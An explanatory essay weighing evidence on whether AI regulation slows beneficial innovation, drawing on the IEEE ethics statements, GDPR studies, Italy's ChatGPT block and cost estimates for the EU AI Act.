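# Whether AI policy and regulation will slow beneficial innovation

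## The 2016 IEEE statement and how a rule can affect innovation

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how organizations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. One of the most common objections is that it slows innovation, because a firm that must spend money and time on compliance will invent less or do its inventing in another country. Supporters answer that clear rules make people more willing to use a new technology, and that some inventions do more harm than good.

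People in this dispute tend to merge three separate questions. The first is whether a rule reduces innovation, which is a factual question but hard to answer. The second is whether the lost innovation was beneficial. Beneficial innovation means new products, methods or discoveries whose benefits to society exceed their harms. The third is whether the rule was worth having anyway, since it may have prevented enough harm to justify losing some beneficial innovation. Most of the evidence concerns only the amount of innovation, but people on both sides often cite it as though it settled the other two questions.

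### The IEEE issue and its later versions

In 2016, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest technical professional organization, released *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems, for public comment. More than a hundred specialists in AI, law, philosophy and policy wrote it in committees. Each committee listed "issues" and gave a short background and a "candidate recommendation" for each.

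The committee on economics and humanitarian questions devoted less than a page to an issue titled "AI policy may slow innovation" ("Any AI policy may slow innovation" in the executive summary). The background begins, "There exists a false concern that policy and regulation necessarily slows down innovation." The committee wrote that society should nonetheless regulate emerging technologies to minimize their adverse effects, and that this requires agile governance. It recommended law and policy nimble enough to keep up with the technology, with rules that protect societal values and "facilitate, rather than unnecessarily stymie, innovation". It also said that governments, industry and civil society should work closely together on these rules.

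The committee cited no study and gave no example, although it supplied reading lists for several other issues in the same chapter. Its claim that rules do not "necessarily" slow innovation would be true if a single rule did not slow it, even if nine in ten did. A legislator considering a bill wants to know how likely a slowdown is and how large it would be. The word "unnecessarily" is similarly unhelpful, because it implies that some slowing may be necessary, and the committee gave no test for telling which. Elsewhere in the same volume, the Law committee asked lawmakers to consider requiring testing and official approval before new AI products reach the market, which would take time.

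The organizers received over two hundred pages of comments and published Version 2 in December 2017, with a new chapter on policy. There the claim turned positive: "Good regulation encourages innovation." The Policy committee also ranked the protection of individuals above innovation, and so took a position on what to do when the two conflict, which the 2016 issue had not done. None of this was official IEEE policy. In IEEE's *Executive Summary* for Version 2 the organizers called the text a working reference tool and its recommendations provisional. (IEEE continues the program today as the Global Initiative 2.0.)

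The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, changed the sentence to "Effective governance encourages innovation and cooperation". Both versions are hard to test, because any rule that stifled an industry can be dismissed as not good or not effective. The Policy committee added a more useful argument in 2019. It warned that without sensible early policy, AI may cause serious failures and deaths, which could provoke rules that needlessly hinder innovation. If so, the realistic alternative to a moderate rule today may be a harsh one after an accident. The committee also wanted governments to acquire more technical expertise so that officials could write rules that support innovation.

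### Permissionless innovation

The opposing view in those years was called "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, set it out in a 2016 book, and *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) applied it to AI. It holds that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default", unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society should deal with problems if they develop. The paper contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which it described as limiting or banning applications in advance for fear of the worst case.

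Thierer and colleagues argued that nobody forecasts technology well, so early rules will often target crises that never come. They also said that American policymakers had handled similar worries about the commercial internet in the 1990s without crushing the industry. And they argued that precaution can defeat its own purpose. In 2016 the White House had proposed "equal opportunity by design", under which engineers would build safeguards against discrimination into data systems from the start. Thierer and colleagues replied that if developers needed permission from several regulators for each new algorithm, the delay could hold back tools that might reduce inequality. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a similar case in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*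 (2019).

The two camps agree in part: the IEEE committee wanted rules that do not needlessly stymie innovation, and Thierer and his co-authors allowed for restrictions where the harm is serious. They differ over who must supply the proof while evidence is scarce. Permissionless innovation puts the burden on whoever wants the rule, when the product is still too new to have a record. A strict precautionary approach puts it on the developer, who cannot easily show that a product is safe before anyone has used it. Much depends on the type of harm. Correcting problems later works well if people can notice the harm, trace it to its source and undo it, but it works badly if the harm is hidden, permanent or very large. The history of the early internet provides little evidence about such harms.

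### How a rule slows innovation

The most obvious way a rule can slow innovation is by displacing other work. Compliance cost is the money, staff time and delay it takes a firm to meet a rule, and an engineer writing risk documentation has less time to improve the product. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a research review for the Brookings Institution, found support for this in studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A firm that can hire more people to do the compliance work loses only money, but a firm short of cash or specialists has to give up projects.

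Much of this cost is fixed, so it does not grow with sales. Suppose a mandatory assessment costs $300,000 per product. That is 30% of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million, and 0.03% for a firm with sales of $1 billion. The small firm may drop the product, sell itself to a larger firm or never start. A rule can therefore reduce the number of new firms while barely affecting the largest ones. Legislators can exempt small firms, but then those firms' products go unchecked, and a firm near the threshold has a reason not to grow.

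Requiring approval before sale delays a product, and the firm must keep paying wages and interest while an agency examines it and it earns nothing. The first product of its kind tends to fare worst, because the agency has no settled way of judging it. In medical devices, according to a study that Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite, the firm with the first device in a new category spends about a third longer in the US approval process than those that follow. The delays shrink when the regulator issues objective guidance. Until then, the first firm bears the expense of establishing how such products will be judged and its competitors benefit for free, which gives firms a reason to let another go first.

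Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what the rules are or will be, or how officials will apply and enforce them. It can delay even a project that a firm expects to be profitable. For example, a hypothetical firm could spend $10 million building an AI tool to screen job applicants. It could not recover that money. Legislators will vote on a bill in a year. The tool will bring in $18 million under the mild version and $6 million under the strict one, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely.

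- If the firm builds now, its expected gain is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 6 − 10 = $2 million.
- If it waits, and builds only after a mild vote, its expected gain is 0.5 × (18 − 10) = $4 million a year from now, or about $3.6 million today at 10% interest.

So the firm waits, although building at once would have paid on average. Now suppose that legislators settle today on a middle version, under which the tool brings in $12 million. The average burden has not changed, but the firm builds immediately. (Certainty alone does not guarantee this: had they settled on the strict version, it would never build.)

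Whether the firm waits depends on resale value and competition. If it could resell its work for the full $10 million, it would have no reason to wait. If a year's delay let a rival take $4 million of the sales, waiting would be worth only about $1.8 million, and the firm would go ahead. Delay can also be useful, because it saves the firm from losing $4 million if the vote is strict.

Vinals Musquera and Brennen call the discouraging effect of uncertainty one of the clearest and most consistent findings in the research, and they judge uncertainty far more disruptive than regulation itself. The finding has broad support, including studies of medical technology, nanomedicine, corporate research spending and patenting. The comparison with regulation has weaker support, because some of the evidence comes from well outside technology regulation (one study concerns monetary policy). A new rule and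 doubts about its meaning also usually arrive together, so researchers struggle to separate their effects. Firms face uncertainty without AI law too, because they still have to guess how courts will apply older law and what the legislature will do next. Vinals Musquera and Brennen think President Trump's 2025 executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws may itself disrupt innovation by making the rules less certain.

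All this is hard to reconcile with the IEEE committee's call for nimble law. A statute that legislators revise every year may keep pace with the technology, but it leaves firms unsure what the rules will be. Vinals Musquera and Brennen prefer stable national laws, with pilot programs and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of a product or a rule) to work out the details first.

### How a rule helps or redirects innovation

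A hospital cannot easily tell a reliable diagnostic model from an unreliable one. If it cannot tell, it will not pay extra for reliability, and careful developers have little reason to invest in it. The argument from trust is that an enforced testing requirement would let the hospital buy with more confidence, and the larger market would make further development more profitable. So far, the measured effects are modest. Vinals Musquera and Brennen report only small gains in consumer trust, and only from some privacy laws.

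Common standards also help innovation. If all hospital systems exchange data in one format, a small company can sell a single component to every hospital instead of having to build a whole system. The Policy committee writing for IEEE in 2019 likewise argued that matching rules across countries lower barriers to trade. But if regulators fix a standard too early, they may lock everyone into a poor design.

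The most ambitious argument of this kind is the Porter hypothesis, the claim that well-designed regulation prompts innovation that offsets part or all of its compliance cost. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed it for environmental rules in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They argued that pollution is often wasted material, and that a limit on it forces managers to examine a process they had ignored, which engineers then redesign and find savings. In the weak form of the hypothesis, regulation prompts some innovation, but that innovation may not pay for itself. In the strong form, the gains exceed the compliance cost, so the firm ends up more profitable than before the rule.

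Economists object to the strong form on the grounds that a profit-seeking firm would have found the savings without a law. Porter and van der Linde answered that managers have limited time and information, so they miss many opportunities to save. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a review of two decades of research by Ambec, Cohen, Elgie and colleagues, found fairly solid support for the weak form and mixed results for the strong one. That research is about environmental rules. An AI equivalent might be a documentation duty that leads a developer to discover errors in its training data, but the research doesn't show how often that would happen or whether the benefit would cover the cost.

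Rules can also change what firms invent without changing how much they invent. A law that made lenders explain each refusal would draw research toward models whose reasoning people can follow, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Under the GDPR, some firms moved from radical new products to incremental improvements, and demand for privacy-protecting technology grew, two shifts that a simple count of new products could miss.

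### Harm avoided and benefit delayed

To judge whether a delay was worth it, one has to compare the harm avoided with the benefit delayed. Suppose that a product brings benefits worth *b* a year and causes harms worth *h* a year. A safety review holds it back for *D* years and leads to a fix that lowers the yearly harm to *k*, and people then use the product for *T* years. Leaving compliance cost aside, the review is worthwhile if

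(*h* − *k*) × *T* > *D* × (*b* − *h*)

With annual benefits of 100 and harms of 30, society loses 70 from a one-year delay. If the fix lowers the harms to 20 a year, the product must be used for more than seven years before the gain from the review exceeds that loss. If the harms were 120, the product was not a beneficial innovation, and delaying it was a gain even without a fix. The inputs are hard to estimate and weigh. The benefit is a forecast, the reviewers may miss the fault, and the people harmed are often not those who benefit.

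Waymo's driverless taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted.

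If the 80% reduction held on freeways, each trip that shifted from a driverless car to a human driver would carry five times the risk of an injury crash, so the ban would cause injuries. But an average over all of the company's driving may not hold on freeways, let alone in a construction zone with workers on foot. There is also too little data for a firm comparison of deaths, because human drivers in the United States average a little over one death per 100 million miles and would have produced only about three over that distance. The ban would also cause fewer injuries if the cars may still use city streets, since some passengers will take a slower ride in the same car instead of switching to a human driver. The ban's overall effect on safety depends mostly on how long it lasts, and therefore on how quickly the company fixes the fault.

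### What researchers count

Researchers can't observe innovation directly, so they rely on measurable proxies such as patents or venture deals, each of which is incomplete.

| Proxy | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | Money that goes into research | Whether anything came of it; part of the total may be compliance work |
| Patents | Inventions that firms choose to protect | Inventions that firms keep secret or give away; patenting habits differ between industries |
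| Venture deals | Investors' bets on young firms | Projects inside established firms; deals also follow interest rates |
| New products in surveys | What firms report as new to them or to the market | Firms that do not respond; some over-report or under-report |
| Start-up formation | New firms | Whether those firms do anything new |

R&D spending can be a very misleading measure of a rule's effect on innovation, because a burdensome rule may increase that spending. Studies of start-ups are subject to survival bias because they miss firms that closed early. Vinals Musquera and Brennen therefore favor combining several indicators, though they add that even a good set does not establish cause. For example, Europe has fewer large technology firms than the United States and, by their figure, about 5% of global AI computing capacity. It has stricter rules, but also smaller venture capital markets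 and differing national legal systems, and a raw comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors.

None of the proxies in the table distinguishes beneficial innovation from other innovation. A patent on a more addictive gambling app counts as much as a patent on a better insulin pump, and accidents that a rule prevented are not counted. A study can therefore show that patents or deals fell after a new rule without showing that the rule made society worse off.

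## Three earlier rules whose effects were measured

To measure what a rule did to innovation, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Most rules make this hard, because they apply to every firm in a country from the same day. Economists have found it easier with French labor duties that start at 50 employees, an EU privacy law that affects some firms much more than others, and an Italian order that cut off access to ChatGPT across the country overnight.

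### French labor rules that start at 50 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Successful inventions tend to make firms grow, so a firm with just under 50 employees has a reason not to invent.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen looked for this effect in the tax and patent records of about 182,000 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, then drops just below 50 employees, which they call an "innovation valley". Beyond 50 it rises again, but less steeply. The slope does not seem to flatten in data from Britain or the United States, where no comparable set of duties starts at 50.

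Firms just below the line might still be unusual for other reasons, perhaps because their owners are less ambitious. So the three economists also checked how firms reacted when demand abroad grew. A French company that already exported cars to China, for example, gained from the Chinese car boom without causing it. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less.

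Getting from the valley to a national figure takes a model. Aghion and colleagues treat the duties as a tax at rate *τ* on the profits of every firm above the line, and infer the tax from the flatter slope. Above the line, patenting rises with size only 94.9% as steeply as below it. In their model this means that

(1 − *τ*)² = 0.949

so the tax is about 2.6%. (The exponent depends on how fast research gets more expensive as a firm tries to invent more, which they took from earlier work on firms of similar size.) A tax of this size lowers total innovation in the model by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

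The valley is good evidence that the threshold discourages patenting, but the 5.7% estimate is much less certain. The gap between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error. When Aghion and colleagues recalculated the loss for many plausible slopes, the middle half of the results ran from 1.0% to 10.5%. Changing the assumptions about the cost of research gives estimates from 2.9% to 9.2%. For exporting manufacturers alone, they estimated a loss of 14% to 15%. In that group, the slopes and the responses to foreign demand gave nearly the same answer, which is some reassurance about the method.

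The missing patents were mostly minor ones. Among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, the dip below 50 employees is barely visible, and the result is similar using a measure of how much a patent's text differs from earlier patents. This makes sense if a small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 brings in too little to cover the cost of the new duties, while a breakthrough brings in more than enough. Firms near the threshold also shifted toward automation, which lets them produce more without hiring. When the model includes both radical and incremental innovation, the estimated loss shrinks only slightly, to 5.3%, partly because radical innovation uses more resources.

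These findings concern only the drawbacks of the rules. In an article for general readers, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen pointed out that the rules could still do more good than harm if society values job security extremely highly.

### The GDPR

The GDPR became law in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. It must state the purpose in advance, keep the data to a minimum, assess serious risks and document its compliance. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

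Most researchers who study the law use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change over the same period in a group that is not. If venture deals grew by 5% in Europe and by 20% in the United States, the estimated effect would be a 15-percentage-point reduction in growth. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

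The best-known study of apps, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), has no such comparison group. It followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. The paper also uses a model of the app market to estimate that the GDPR lowers consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run.

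In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns objected that the study lacked a control condition and a key variable, and had probably overestimated how many apps left. Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt the result in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the research. Google changed its review process and removed low-quality apps around the same time, and Apple's store had no comparable loss of apps. Europe supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue, so it would be odd if a European law had removed a third of all apps.

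The number of exits is weak evidence of how much value was lost, and some of the apps may have depended on data that their users would not knowingly have shared. The fall in entry is more worrying. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts would lose some future successes along with the failures. The estimate of consumer surplus is an attempt to measure value instead of counting apps, but it leaves out the privacy benefits. The GDPR's share of the loss is also smaller if Google's purge or some other change caused part of the drop.

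Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States before and after May 2018. Martin and von Grafenstein, summarizing three studies of this kind, report that the monthly number of EU deals fell by roughly 22% to 25% relative to the United States and to earlier trends, and the average deal size by up to 33.8%. Young and data-reliant companies lost the most, mainly because American investors pulled back. European venture investment as a whole kept growing until 2021, so these relative declines reflect slower growth.

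These numbers may overstate the damage for two reasons. First, if an American fund backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses one deal but the gap between the regions widens by two. Second, American investment in AI rose sharply from 2018 and more than doubled by 2020, while European investment in AI stagnated. Martin and von Grafenstein raise the AI boom as an objection to a study of cloud computing, but it seems to apply to venture deals too.

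After the GDPR, German firms shifted slightly from radical to incremental products. Blind, Niebel and Rammer's survey of German businesses found no fall in total innovation output up to 2020. But by Martin and von Grafenstein's summary, sales from incremental products (new to the firm but not to the market) rose by 1.8%, while sales from radical products (new to the market) fell by 0.9%. This may be a mild Porter effect, in which firms that had to reorganize their data found ways to improve existing products. Martin and von Grafenstein, however, suspect that many of the incremental products were just old ones altered to comply with the law. Even firms that called the GDPR a hindrance reported higher incremental sales, so they apparently did not value these products much.

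This is the reverse of the French result, where incremental innovation fell but radical innovation did not. The results probably differ because the French duties add costs when a firm grows, so the firm wants a large gain in return, while the GDPR makes it harder to use personal data in new ways, which favors adapting existing products.

Frey and Presidente made the broadest comparison of profits, covering firms in 61 countries with more and less exposure to EU markets. As Vinals Musquera and Brennen report, profits at heavily exposed firms fell by 8% on average and sales by 2%. Small technology firms did worse, while big IT service providers showed no significant decline. These effects are large, but lower profits don't necessarily mean less innovation. A company that stops selling its users' data loses profit even if it invents as much as before. Frey and Presidente found that the total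 number of new patents did not change, though firms patented more privacy technology.

Martin and von Grafenstein expected modest effects at most, and had planned to call their review "Much Ado about Little?". They concluded instead that the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe, although they reject several of the papers that critics of the law often cite. The cloud study, for instance, found that by 2020 European firms stored 26% less data than American ones, relative to earlier trends. But the largest drop was among manufacturers, who are unlikely to hold more personal data than software companies do. Another study, which concluded that the law drove clinical trials out of Europe, did not account for Covid.

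The reviewers also report some gains. The law created a market for compliance software, though American companies now dominate it. Among 11 large US financial corporations, those with more European business invested more in machine learning, apparently because the GDPR had forced them to organize their data. European firms also patented slightly more AI methods that need little data, but their total AI patenting fell by 1.1%. The reviewers found only one empirical study of whether the GDPR increased trust, and it found no increase.

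Their negative verdict relies heavily on surveys. Every year since 2020, at least 56% of the German companies that answered a poll by Bitkom, a digital-industry association, have said that the GDPR made innovation projects fail or kept them from starting. In 2019 the figure was 14%. Surveys by ZEW, an economic research institute, report less harm. In 2019, 35% of firms said that the law complicated innovation, under 5% that it helped and 40% that it had no effect. Managers can easily blame an unpopular law for projects that would have failed anyway. The effects that researchers have measured are mostly small, but the data generally end around 2021, and the harm may have built up since. It therefore seems fairly clear that the GDPR has hindered innovation, but not by how much.

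Europeans may also have gained little privacy in return. European websites cut their use of tracking and similar tools by about 15% right after May 2018 but had largely returned to the old level by the end of the year. Martin and von Grafenstein attribute the rebound partly to lenient enforcement. Apps became less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the app study, but another study in the review found that the number of trackers inside apps hardly changed. If enforcement is weak, firms may pay for the paperwork while much of the tracking continues.

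### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, OpenAI cut off ChatGPT for users in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority held that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Service resumed on April 28, after OpenAI added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Economists treated the order as a natural experiment because it came without warning and affected only one country.

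The first result to attract notice came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reported that output, measured as software releases, fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. But only about 2.4% of users made a release on a given day. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organization, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

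A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 users over four working days on either side of the block and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of code, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think beginners may have been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognize, but could not rule out that ChatGPT was just a distraction.

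*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and again found a different result. It tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the four-week block, Italian users' productivity (a count of new projects, code updates and proposed changes) was 6.4% lower than it would otherwise have been, and it returned to its earlier level afterwards. Italian users also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. In this study, having ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most.

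Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to show the effect, because software work moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. That could explain why the larger GitHub study found no overall loss. It may also explain the conflicting results for beginners, since their early gain had begun to shrink within the first week. The estimates apply to the ChatGPT of spring 2023. Programmers now have far more capable tools, so the same block would probably slow their work more.

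Many Italians got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, jumped within days, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Employees had fewer ways around it, because many companies forbid VPNs on their devices. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available during the ban. Because of these alternatives, the studies probably understate what programmers would lose without any AI tools.

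Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Shares of Italian firms in the industries best placed to use ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, did about 9% worse than the comparison implied, and shares of small and young firms also underperformed. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. The exposed firms' shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT came back.

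A month without a chatbot is unlikely to have destroyed 9% of a company's value, which depends on many years of future earnings. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had started to worry about further regulation. If so, the fall in these firms' share prices reflects regulatory uncertainty more than lost work. Something else may also have lowered prices that spring. The version published in 2025, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 9%. The evidence on analysts is cleaner because those inside and outside Italy were covering the same companies. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the block.

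The Italian studies provide little evidence about the effects of a lasting safety duty. The block took a finished product away from its users without notice, whereas a safety duty usually leaves the product on sale, gives the developer time to prepare and raises the cost of making it. The studies therefore measure how much people relied on ChatGPT. They cannot show whether OpenAI or anyone else would invent less under a permanent rule, which would take years to find out, or whether a safer product would be worth the expense. The age checks and the right to object, which are closer to an ordinary regulatory duty, stayed in place after April 28, and programmers' output still recovered.

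### What carries over to AI law

The GDPR restricts an input, personal data, while AI laws mostly add duties to test, document and disclose. A start-up that cannot get data may have no product, while having to write a risk assessment only adds to its costs. Martin and von Grafenstein note that researchers have not worked out how much of the GDPR's effect comes from lost data and how much from compliance work. Without that split, nobody can estimate an AI law's effect as a fraction of the 8% fall in profits or the drop in venture deals.

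The GDPR's heavier burden on small firms would partly carry over to AI law, since any law with fixed costs weighs more on them. But the GDPR also favored large companies because they already had customers willing to share data with them, an advantage a testing duty would not give them. The French study is relevant to any AI law that exempts firms below a certain size, since firms just under the threshold may innovate less. Its more hopeful finding, that radical inventions mostly survive, probably holds only if the duties cost about the same for every product. A law that requires the most testing for the newest kinds of system could push firms toward safe, incremental products, as the GDPR seems to have done.

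Vagueness is the problem most likely to recur. The GDPR sets out broad principles and leaves firms to work out what these mean in each case. Six years after it took effect, nearly 80% of German companies in Bitkom's survey had not fully implemented it, and about as many called legal uncertainty a key challenge. The two reviewers disagree about the remedy. Martin wants to loosen the restrictions on data, while von Grafenstein thinks that the law already permits much of what firms are afraid to do and that clearer guidance would solve more of the problem. Martin's proposal has little bearing on an AI law that mainly requires tests and paperwork, but von Grafenstein's applies directly, because a developer told to take "appropriate" measures against risk also has to guess what will satisfy the regulator.

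## The EU AI Act: predicted costs, first evidence and postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The law sorts AI systems by risk, according to the Commission's *AI Act* overview. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or robot-assisted surgery, have the heaviest duties. They must check the training data, keep records, explain the system to its users, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. They also need a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) and must complete a conformity assessment before sale. Developers of chatbots and image generators mainly have to make clear that AI is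 involved, and most other systems face no new duties. Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties have not taken effect.

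### The €29,000 estimate

The most familiar prediction is that each high-risk system will cost its developer about €29,000 a year. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) finished for the Commission in the month it proposed the Act. They listed the tasks that the Act's main requirements would create, estimated how long each would take a normally efficient firm, and priced the time at €32 an hour. The tasks came to 343 hours, or €10,977. Security testing (€5,000), extra data (€500) and a fifth of an employee's time (€12,800) bring the total to €29,277.

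This cost is for a hypothetical system worth €170,000, and equals 17% of its value. Renda and colleagues assumed that the cost would double for a system worth twice as much. They also assumed that the firm did none of this work already, which is unlikely for a task like testing accuracy. But companies they consulted thought the hourly rate of €32 was too low. Although they call the cost annual, they count it only once per system in their EU-wide total. If the full amount recurred every year, five years of compliance would cost 86% of the system's value.

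For a ten-person firm with sales of €1 million, €29,277 is about 3% of sales. The quality management system, which Renda and colleagues costed separately, would be a much heavier burden. Their figures come from an expert at Philips who knew the equivalent rules for medical devices, and six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought them the most realistic. For a firm with *n* employees (up to 100), one product and no existing quality system, they give

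first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × *n*/100

The fixed cost is between €167,100 and €235,625, and the variable cost between €97,300 and €165,825.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–€252,000 | €17,700–€25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–€319,000 | €4,300–€6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–€401,000 | €2,600–€4,000 |

The ten-person firm would spend about a fifth of its sales. More than €60,000 of that pays for one full-time person to maintain the system, a cost that is no lower for smaller firms. If a company with 10,000 employees spent ten times as much as the 100-person firm with the highest costs, it would pay about €400 per employee. It would probably also have a quality system already, which costs far less to upgrade than to build.

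The final Act is somewhat easier on small firms because it lets developers of most standalone high-risk systems assess their own conformity. Without outside audits and reviews, the same formula gives about €130,000 to €185,000 for a firm of ten people.

Renda and colleagues did not estimate the cost of delayed market entry, though they called it a major cost. Some companies told them they might avoid making regulated products altogether. In this kind of accounting, such decisions lower the predicted cost of the law, because a product that nobody makes incurs no compliance cost. But if the product would have been beneficial, dropping it is the kind of loss that critics of regulation worry about.

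Critics soon derived much larger numbers from the same study. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also predicted costs of up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system. The €31 billion comes from applying the 17% to all the AI spending that Renda and colleagues projected for the EU from 2021 to 2025. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, pointed out in a rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk and that most firms already do some of the required work. The original study's own totals for those five years add up to about €4.4 billion, including conformity assessment.

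CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was less convincing. It said Mueller had probably just added the set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but the original study adds the same two costs and reaches €401,450 for a firm of 100 people. The figure is a fair upper limit for the first year, but the cost drops to about €71,000 in later years. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, used the first-year cost to warn that a small firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin would lose 40% of its profits. In later years the loss would be about 7%.

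### The critics' case and the reply

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote the most influential criticism. In his 2024 report to the Commission, he argued that the regulatory burden was one of the main causes of Europe's weak competitiveness, because firms spend money on paperwork that they could have spent on research. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act until the risks were clearer.

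*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper by Tomić and Dragičević (2026), includes several similar complaints from company leaders. Elon Musk blamed the GDPR for limits on the data that X can use to train AI. Meta and Apple held back AI products from Europe, with Meta objecting to the GDPR and Apple to the EU's competition rules for large platforms. These cases provide little evidence about the AI Act, because the complaints were about other laws, but they do show that Europeans sometimes get new products late, which is a real loss to them.

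In *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, Jones (2025) reported for the news site Semafor on a 2025 survey by The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies. A third of the small European developers surveyed had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, and 60% had not. Nearly 60% of the European developers said that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small US companies.

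Since the United States has no comparable federal law, the American figure suggests that many of the European delays have little to do with the AI Act. The remaining gap of about 16 points reflects every difference between European and American rules, including the GDPR. The developers mostly blamed data handling and safety checks for the lost features, and the Act's high-risk duties had not started when they answered. The figures also don't show what the features did, and removing one that exposed customers' data, for example, would not be a loss of beneficial innovation.

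Interviews give a better idea of how firms are adapting. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation with support from the German AI Association, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Most participants supported the Act's aims, but companies struggled to tell whether their products were high-risk and who was responsible when one firm built on another's model. Interviewees described longer development times, skeptical investors, companies avoiding high-risk products and, in some cases, deliberate non-compliance. Some saw compliance as a competitive advantage. The researchers chose their interviewees for variety, so the study does not show how common these reactions are.

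Defenders of EU regulation reply that Europe lags for other reasons. Tomić and Dragičević tried to measure these by comparing research spending as a share of GDP in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They attribute 51% of the gap between the EU and the United States to fragmented capital markets, 48% to Europe's smaller high-tech industries and 34% to lower public research funding. Their estimate for regulation is 1.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. Draghi's report also lists weak capital markets and scattered research funding as causes, so the two sides agree on many of the causes.

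The 1.7% figure is weak evidence about AI law, because Tomić and Dragičević measured regulation with an OECD index of product-market rules, such as those on licensing and state ownership, and their data end before the AI Act came into force. The analysis also counts some effects of regulation under other causes. If a privacy law deters investors, as the GDPR seems to have done, the damage appears as a shortage of venture capital. Public research funding is part of total research spending, so it would explain some of the gap by definition. Capital markets and industry mix probably matter more than regulation, but this analysis cannot show that regulation hardly matters.

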